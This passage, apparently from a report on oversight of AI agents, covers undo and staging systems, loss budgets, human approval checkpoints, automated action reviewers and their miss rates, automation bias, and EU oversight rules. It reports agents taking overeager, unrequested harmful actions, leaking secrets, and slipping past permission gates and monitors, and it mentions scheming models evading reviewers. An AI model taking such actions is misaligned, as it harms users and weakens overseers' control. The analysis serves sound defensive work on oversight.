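The automatic rollback works only for problems that the system measures. If the new page charged half price, payments would go through normally and the release would continue. Restoring the old page would not cancel orders that customers had already placed.

### Compensating transactions

Some actions take effect at another company as soon as the agent requests them. A compensating transaction is a later action that offsets one of these, such as cancelling a booking. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with staging.

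An agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then writes a confirmation email. Atomix, the software between the agent and its tools, lets the reservations go through immediately but holds the email until they have all succeeded, because an email can't be unsent. If one reservation fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other reservations in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The flight is refundable, but the hotel charges a cancellation fee, so the customer may still lose some money.

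The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out because something else in the task had failed or changed.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0% |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work | 40% |
| Compensation alone | 80% |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labelled | 60% |

Two other methods also stopped every invalid email but required more programming for each tool. As the last row shows, Atomix can't protect against an action that its designers have wrongly classified as reversible.

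In a separate test on retail customer service, the researchers made tool calls fail 30% of the time. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes, compared with 53% when it restored a checkpoint. That difference could easily be chance. With six other approaches, it completed between 0% and 7%. Atomix added less than 10 microseconds per step, a negligible delay. But if a task includes two permanent actions, such as emails sent through different services, one may succeed before the other fails, and Atomix can then only report the problem.

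### From reversible steps to a permanent disclosure

A chain of steps that each look harmless can end in permanent damage. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, give the example of an agent that investigates an outage:

1. The agent reads the application's logs, which contain an API key, a kind of password that programs use. The logs stay as they were.
2. It runs commands that summarise the failures. Anyone could delete the summary.
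3. It writes a note on how to fix the problem. The company could restore the earlier version.
4. It sends a message based on the summary to the on-call team's Slack channel. If the key is in the message, everyone in the channel can now read it.

A reviewer checking each step separately might approve all four, since the team needs a notification. But deleting the message would not remove the key from copies or from the memory of anyone who had read it. Replacing the key would offset the harm if nobody had used it yet. If the logs had contained customers' medical details, the company could not have replaced them.

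Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, makes local changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which results came from which sources, so it can trace the Slack message back to the log before releasing it. This works better than searching the message for the exact text of the key, because the agent might have rewritten or encoded the key. Keeping keys out of logs in the first place would be safer still.

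Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in the researchers' test before they caused permanent effects, while controls modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle risks they did not anticipate. When a person approved every flagged action, tasks took 31.4 seconds on average, up about 23% from 25.6 seconds.

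Cordon undid local changes in about four milliseconds, and the agent could resume work correctly in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command left dozens of stray changes, and the agent could not resume correctly in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up failed in three trials because it did not restore file permissions.

### When a confirmation goes missing

Undoing an action also depends on knowing whether it happened. Suppose an agent renews a subscription for $1,200, the payment goes through, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice.

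*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in this situation. Two small models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered in only 46.7% of those cases after a lost confirmation. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in about 21% and 22% when they just tried again, so a more capable model did not solve the problem.

Attaching a unique label to each request helps prevent duplicates, because the receiving service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. When every service in the test did this, Gemini and GLM recovered in 97% of cases and produced no duplicates. A company choosing a payment provider for its agents should therefore check that the provider supports these labels.

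In four tasks where a failure interrupted a change with several parts, agents never recovered by retrying, with or without labels. Checking the system's state before retrying raised recovery to 26%, but every recovery came from one task, where the agent could see what was missing and finish the change.

Checking first can also mislead an agent because, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains, the agent may find no sign of a payment while the first request is still on its way. The final record can also look correct even though the agent took an extra permanent action. For example, a customer's record might show one renewal when the agent sent two confirmation emails.

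### The Irreversibility Budget

Even when each action is limited, many agents can together cause a large permanent loss. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) propose a shared budget from which each action deducts the loss that would remain after any refund, cancellation or repair. Parkinson and colleagues' elastic least privilege also uses a budget, but its deductions are for the access an agent holds rather than for what the agent does with that access.

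In the main example, 50 purchasing agents work for a company that can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per purchase. On average, the company can recover 75% of a purchase's price, so a $15,000 purchase has an expected loss of $3,750. If a price alert leads each of the 50 agents to make three such purchases, the expected loss is $562,500, even though every purchase is within the $50,000 limit.

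To allow for bad luck, the budget charges more than the average loss. It uses an amount that the actual loss should exceed only one time in 20, which in this example is 52% of the price:

charge = 0.52 × purchase price

A $15,000 purchase therefore costs $7,800 of the budget. Software outside the agent reserves this amount before the purchase and allows it only if:

charges already reserved or spent + new charge ≤ budget

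The company could make 32 such purchases before the budget ran out. Their expected loss would be $120,000, about half of what the company can tolerate. The software confirms the charge when the purchase goes through and releases it if the agent cancels.

In 300 simulated runs, agents with only individual limits exceeded the company's tolerance every time, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents and the same tolerance, the factor was 48. The shared budget prevented this in every run. Halting all purchases once losses reached the limit worked less well, because the system detected losses only after the agents had committed to them. When detection was delayed, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

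The budget also blocked useful work. It allowed all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of the burst of purchases that followed, and later purchases had to wait until the budget refilled.

The hardest part is setting the charges. In the simulation, whose numbers are invented, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs when the charges were half the correct amount. When an event reduced the recoverable share from 75% to 25% for every purchase at once, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, while the account still showed the company to be safe. This is a serious weakness, because the events that make many agents act together may also make refunds harder to get. Data leaks and damage to a reputation also have no obvious price. A daily cap on the total value of non-refundable purchases would be cruder but much easier to get right.

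### Where undo fails

Reading sensitive data changes nothing in the database, but a rollback cannot erase what the reader has learned. Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS therefore prompts the user for permission before an agent opens files such as private keys. Revoking that permission later does not remove the information from the agent's working memory, and even a new session does not remove copies the agent has already sent elsewhere.

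An undo window helps only if someone notices the damage before it closes. In the file-damage reports where this was known, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unnoticed damage is probably higher, because people rarely report what they have not seen. A 48-hour window that opens on a Friday evening closes on Sunday evening, before most office staff return. A company that reconciles its accounts once a month needs to be able to reverse accounting changes for longer than a month. Longer windows take up more storage, and keeping deleted personal data may conflict with privacy rules. In the *NaSh* (2025) design for undoing commands, making a change final frees the resources that undo required.

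Actions are also harder to reverse once other people have built on the agent's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then added a colleague's later edit. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created erased a row that someone had since added. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared it with the starting state would have reported success. Merging also can't undo the plans a customer has already made around a wrong delivery date.

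Buyers may find it hard to learn how a product handles recovery. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring, but only two clearly described recovery. Some systems may have recovery features that their documents leave out, so buyers should ask for a demonstration.

Easy undo may also make people less careful. There seems to be little direct evidence of this with agents, but it is a reasonable worry. If undo recovers 80% of each loss, the benefit disappears once a company becomes careless enough to let through five times as many harmful actions. Systems like YoloFS also leave most of the review until the end, when a tired user may face a long list of changes and accept them all. The greatest danger is that people become just as careless about actions that can't be undone, so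 those actions should still require approval beforehand.

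## When does a human checkpoint catch a bad action?

Requiring approval before a permanent action protects an organisation only if the approver sometimes refuses. People are most likely to catch a bad action when they have few decisions to make, can see what each action would do, and have the time, knowledge and authority to say no. An ordinary permission prompt meets few of these conditions. In an experiment that placed one dangerous command among a coding agent's routine requests, people approved the dangerous command 86% of the time.

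### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. Its auto mode replaces these prompts with a separate model that allows or blocks each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that compared the two.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software, which was built for the study, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt could not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

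The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start. Even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue is only part of the problem.

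An inattentive person adds very little to automated review. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, much as two AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

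In the earlier hypothetical example, a reviewer caught half of the 20 harmful actions that got past an agent's permissions, leaving expected damage of $2,000. If the reviewer caught 13.6% of them, about 17 would get through and the expected damage would rise to about $3,460, while at 89% about two would get through and the damage would fall to $440.

The 13.6% figure is not a reliable forecast for every workplace. Anthropic sells the product and published the figure to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something, and some may have assumed that no command could do real harm in a test environment. A developer protecting her own company's database would probably be more careful. The experiment measured how well people review requests when they are busy with something else and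 nobody has asked them to look for danger, which makes it a reasonable test of an ordinary permission prompt but a poor test of a trained reviewer.

### Single prompts and whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

The contrast suggests that people engage more with a plan, which describes the whole job and arrives while it is still easy to change. It doesn't prove that they are better at spotting danger in a plan, since a user may reject one simply because she wants a different design.

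A good plan also offers little protection if the agent can depart from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Approving a plan is much more useful when software holds the agent to it, or stops the agent when it tries to depart from it so that a person can decide whether to allow the change.

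Some jobs need a check partway through. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared intermediate confirmations with a single confirmation at the end, using simulated agents that made mistakes such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item in a shopping basket. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the 48 participants preferred the intermediate confirmations. An early check can also save work, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will otherwise build on its mistake.

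Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they supervise agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster.

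These are self-reports, and people are probably less careful than they say. But the answers also show that they direct their attention sensibly. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A company can help by sending people only these kinds of requests.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

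This comparison fits the experiment's result, but it is weaker evidence and would not be convincing by itself. Users chose their own mode, so people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The grading model may have misjudged what some users wanted. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flagged each kind of session.

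### Rules that people write in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry would make better decisions if they made them before an agent was waiting for an answer.

Each participant supervised a fictional assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The participant's instructions required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages, permanently deleting an old work timesheet or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge.

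One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, automated review allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group chose a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

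| Design | Overreach blocked | Average prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than people with automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

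The rules protected people so poorly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Under the "ask" rules, participants were asked about 199 overreach actions and approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. The choice was easiest for private information, because the day's task required no actions of that kind and "never" would have blocked the overreach without interfering with the task. Even so, only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information.

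People who wrote rules also approved a larger share of the overreach they saw, 66.8% compared with 40.3% among those asked to approve each action. The reason is unclear from Yan's study. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, or the difference may have arisen because the two groups saw different sets of actions. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so an organisation should not treat that feeling as evidence of protection.

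In automated review, the model correctly referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. An automated reviewer that passes doubtful cases to a person therefore cannot be stricter on those cases than that person is. If an action should never happen, the system should block it without giving anyone the option to approve it.

Participants had no real money or private data at stake, and they had little chance to write precise rules with four broad categories. Some of the approvals may also have been reasonable. A user who accepts $12 of travel insurance that she didn't request has agreed to something new, and the checkpoint worked because she got to decide. Approving a command that destroys her files would be harder to defend.

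Yan's participants had no software background, yet they blocked far more bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. The studies differ too much to isolate the reason, but it probably helped that Yan described each action in plain language, showed at most 18 prompts, and designed seven of the 18 actions to overreach. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts, and people are likely to stop looking for something they almost never find.

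Yan suggests helping people write narrower rules as they work. If someone repeatedly approves messages to one colleague, the system could offer to allow messages to that colleague and keep asking about everyone else. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

### How much does automated review miss?

Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. In Anthropic's first results, from March 2026, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions, or about nine. With a sample this small, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

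*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. This reviewer judges only actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox. The table gives the share of bad actions that each company's reviewer missed.

| Reviewer and test | Missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
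| Anthropic, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, the commands shown to testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| OpenAI, synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |

The companies chose or commissioned all of these tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found that auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to a very different workload rather than to an error in those figures.

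An organisation that relies on automated review therefore needs to know how ambiguous its instructions are. "Pay invoice 4127" gives a reviewer something definite to compare with the agent's action, while "sort out the supplier's account" does not.

A stricter reviewer also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic's reviewer has a quick first stage that missed 6.6% of the 52 overeager actions but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first stage flags, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. A hospital or bank might reasonably prefer the stricter setting for actions it cannot undo.

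Independent evaluators at Trajectory Labs also tested auto mode against prompt injection, and none of their 720 attacks succeeded. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against the same models without permission checks, so the models' own resistance explains most of this result. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who had predicted a security disaster for coding agents that year, wrote that he would like more independent confirmation.

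Automated review is clearly better than a stream of approval prompts, partly because many users would switch the prompts off. It is less clear whether it is better than review by a careful expert. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI says its automated reviewer does not guarantee security and should not be treated as protection against a scheming model.

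The most practical arrangement uses automated review so that fewer decisions reach a person. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times.

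### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example by approving a payment because the agent recommends it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out.

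Automated review may reduce the first kind and increase the second. A manager who sees only the requests a reviewer has flagged may assume that everything else was safe. Someone still has to check a sample of the actions the reviewer allowed.

This bias long predates AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 aviation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. It also cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Expertise therefore helps reviewers but does not make them immune to the bias.

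Adding an explanation to each request can make people rely on a machine even more. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer who reads "this payment matches the purchase order" has a reason to stop looking, but she can check the claim in a few seconds if the request links to the order and shows the two amounts side by side.

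Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces over-reliance on it. A finance clerk could read the invoice and enter the amount and account number before the system shows what the agent proposes to pay. The system would then flag any difference. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it suits large payments better than routine ones.

Mitchell and colleagues worry that reviewers will get worse at their job over months or years. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "irony of automation", in which operators lose the skill and awareness they need when a machine fails because it has taken over more of their work. A clerk who has spent two years only approving an agent's payments may no longer recognize a suspicious invoice. Companies may also use approvals to judge or train their agents. Careless approvals could then reward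 an agent for writing confident summaries that are easy to accept, making the next reviewer's job harder.

Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from other kinds of automation or from people's own reports. The long-term effect on people who supervise agents is still uncertain. But their suggestion that reviewers regularly do some of the work without AI is sensible even if the decline turns out to be modest.

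### Showing the effect of an action

An attentive reviewer can still lack the information to make a good decision. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of file damage and leaks and found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of them. These prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

The effect may also depend on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the company's auditor only the totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, but the file contains the raw invoice data. A reviewer who sees only the final request cannot know this.

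They tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each design, made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
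| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last design, the screen quoted the user's instruction to send only the totals. Just above the buttons, it displayed a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer could open the log entries that supported this statement. The screen did not show whether the action broke the rules, so she had to judge that herself.

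Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect added 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but that further gain could easily have been chance. Reviewers did decide faster with the statement than with a full log, which is a good reason to use it. It gave no advantage when the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe actions with either design.

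In a study where half the requests were unsafe, people using the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request would probably do worse. The screen's statement of an action's effect also depends on software that tracks where the data came from, so reviewers cannot consider an effect that the software misses. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

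### Time, expertise and authority to refuse

A person can spend 33 seconds on each decision only if there are few of them. At that rate, reviewing the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample would take one person 6.6 hours, while reviewing the three that reached the user would take less than two minutes. An organisation that sends all 720 to one employee is in effect choosing careless approval, even if it has a policy on human oversight.

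The checkpoint must also come before the consequence. Shi and DiFranzo point out that approval comes too late once a payment has been made or a message sent. Only six of the 63 public papers and documents they examined made clear when a system stops for approval.

The software should decide when to stop for human approval, because agents are unreliable at choosing when to ask. *DelegationBench* compared how often ten models asked for permission when judging a proposed action and when carrying out the task themselves. Every model asked less often when acting, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Agents that do consult the user overstep less often, but a company that needs approval for every new supplier should build that rule into the payment system.

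Reviewers need to understand the work they are checking. A lawyer can recognise an unusual clause in a contract, while an office manager may see only that the document looks complete. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend choosing a reviewer who does not benefit from approval. For example, a salesperson with a monthly target is a poor choice to review the discounts an agent offers to close a sale.

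Giving reviewers the authority to refuse an action is not enough if using it puts them at a disadvantage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends ensuring that employees can override a system without damaging their careers, which is difficult when managers judge them by how many cases they complete. It also suggests asking for a written reason whether a reviewer agrees or disagrees. Approving is easier than refusing if only refusals require a written reason.

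An organisation can test whether its checkpoint works by planting harmless requests that reviewers should refuse, as Anthropic did with its testers. Suppose a company plants 40 bad payment requests over several months and its reviewers catch ten. Its estimated catch rate is then 25%, which is much more useful than the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment because it reflects the company's own staff and work. Planted requests may also keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find. The requests need to be set up so that approving one has no effect.

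Mitchell and colleagues list several other remedies, including breaks, shifts and tracking how long each review takes. A reviewer who spends less and less time on each request but approves the same share may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer who knows the company times reviews can wait before clicking.

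### The EU's human oversight rules

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending. The requirement probably won't apply to most agents that write code or process invoices, but it may well apply to an agent that ranks job applicants.

The current text of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

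Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is a weaker remedy than fewer decisions or a clearer screen, since a person who knows about the bias may still approve the fiftieth request without reading it. The article requires effective oversight, but it does not limit how many decisions one person may face or require companies to test whether their overseers catch mistakes.

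The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). A company that uses an agent to screen job applicants has about a year to find out how many bad recommendations its reviewers catch.

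## What do the restrictions cost, and when are they worth it?

Restrictions are most likely to be worth their cost when they apply only to the few actions that could do serious damage. An organisation that applies them to everything may spend more than it saves, and its staff may start switching them off. In an invoice example with mostly invented numbers, requiring approval for every action costs a company more than having no limits. Checking only the most consequential 5% of actions cuts its total cost by almost two-thirds.

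### Five kinds of cost

The most visible drawback of the restrictions is the time they take from reviewers, who spend seconds on each approval and much longer checking finished work. Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the time spent checking a "verification tax" and points out that faulty AI-generated code can look very much like correct code.

Waiting for review can delay work by hours, even when the review itself is quick. LinearB's *AI in software development*, based on the software vendor's data from 8.1 million pull requests (proposed code changes), reports that agents' pull requests wait 17.6 hours before anyone starts reviewing them, compared with 3.4 hours for work done without AI. Once reviewers start, they get through the agents' work faster, which suggests that the queue causes much of the delay.

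Restrictions can also stop work the organisation wants done. Noyan's permission classifier withheld something necessary in 21% of tasks. At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, has blocked at least one action in about 10% of coding sessions since mid-May. False alarms alone could produce that figure. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's earlier tests, about a tenth of sessions with 26 actions each would include a wrongful block even if no agent ever overstepped. The Gusto figure therefore doesn't establish what Anthropic takes it as evidence for, that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate work.

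Restrictions also take work to set up and maintain, because someone has to write the rules and revise them when the work changes. Garner Health, a healthcare company, relied on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands before it made auto mode the default for its 550 employees. Maintenance also grows with output. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the higher volume led Spotify to change its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll back changes.

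The hardest loss to measure is work that nobody attempts because of the restrictions, since a company that had always worked under them would have no record of what it was missing. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight, and they have pull requests finished and ready for review by morning. If those agents needed a person's approval every few minutes, they would stop soon after the engineers went home.

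### Do fewer prompts mean more output?

Anthropic says auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't say exactly whom it compared them with, or whether it adjusted for differences between the groups.

Those differences could be large. Auto mode was opt-in at the time, and early adopters are probably heavier users who would have shipped more anyway. They may also have more work that suits long unattended runs. But some people in the comparison group were probably already skipping prompts, which would bias the 25% in the other direction, understating the gain over approving every action.

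Anthropic is well placed to settle this because it made auto mode the default for some plans in August and planned to do so for others later. It could compare users before and after the switch, and check that change against users still waiting for it. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it is reasonable to believe that fewer prompts raise output, but not to rely much on the 25% figure.

Auto mode also keeps an important human check, since engineers at Adobe and Nuro still review the finished pull requests. Removing prompts during the work therefore gives reviewers more to check at the end.

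### Has code review become the bottleneck?

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* combines data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. With the most autonomous tools, commits (saved changes to code) rose by a cumulative 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. The study attributes the smaller gains in projects and releases to human bottlenecks, which could include deciding what to build as well as reviewing it.

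*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides more direct evidence on review. It compares how work changed at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to finished software. A November update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reads it as further evidence that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

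Reviews may be slower because reviewers have too many changes to read or because the changes are worse, and the two causes call for different remedies. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the Harvard paper, favours the second explanation because requests for revision nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat. If that is right, reviewers spend part of the extra time catching faulty code, and a company that shortened its reviews would ship more of it. The summary also notes that stricter approval rules after outages might explain some of the effect.

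The same article describes a project where the only person who could approve changes was a senior engineer who looked at a junior colleague's work about once a week. A second qualified approver would have shortened the wait without weakening the check.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review and stands to benefit from that answer. Less conveniently for the sponsor, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code those same agents wrote, and only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

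AI review alone doesn't seem to clear the backlog of code waiting for review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at one large software company and found that those who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Perhaps the people with the longest queues were the most likely to try it, which would hide a benefit. The developers rated three strategies as most useful: adding staff and support for review, making authors check more before they submit, and directing reviewers' attention to what matters most.

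A 25% increase in pull requests is therefore worth less than it sounds. If reviewers are already the constraint, much of the extra work will wait in their queue, and each hour they spend approving trivial changes will delay important ones, in addition to costing their salary.

### When people avoid the rule

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent of users had either switched the checks off at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

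Some of these rules are sensible rather than evasive. Letting an agent run a project's own tests without asking, for example, saves attention for riskier requests. But 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any code in languages such as Python. (Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all command-line users or only of those with rules.) The second group has given up nearly as much protection as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can.

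Lost protection of this kind is a cost of the original rule, and a company that counts only the seconds people spend on prompts will leave it out. A rough way to include it is:

protection = share of bad actions the check catches × share of bad actions that go through the check

Suppose a finance director must approve every new supplier and catches 90% of the fraudulent ones. Approval takes four days, so staff avoid it for a third of new suppliers by paying with a company card. If fraud is equally common on both routes, the rule stops 60% of it. Under a lighter rule, a colleague might confirm the supplier's bank details by phone the same day. If this check catches 75% of fraudulent suppliers and staff avoid it only 5% of the time, it stops 71% of the fraud. The director's approval would be better only if staff avoided it for fewer than about one supplier in five.

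The strict rule may do even worse than this, because the payments that skip the queue are unlikely to be typical. Staff skip it when a payment is urgent, and a fraudster has good reason to make a false invoice look urgent.

Avoidance is especially easy in Claude Code because individual users can change the settings. A limit in a payment system is much harder to switch off, but people can still get around it, for instance by splitting a $9,000 invoice in two to stay under a $5,000 threshold. A company should look for such workarounds before it tightens a rule. If it finds many, a faster approval may protect it better than a stricter one. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

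### Approval boards before agents

Software companies argued about the drawbacks of approvals long before AI agents arrived. Many send significant changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the team that decides whether a change may go live. DORA, a research programme that is now part of Google, surveyed almost 1,000 software professionals about this practice for its *Accelerate State of DevOps* report (2019).

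DORA sorted respondents into four groups by how often their teams released software, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they recovered from failures, and what share of changes failed. The top group released several times a day, and at most 15% of its changes failed. The bottom group released between once a month and once every six months, and roughly half its changes failed. Respondents whose organisations required approval from an outside board or senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be in the bottom group. Those who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group.

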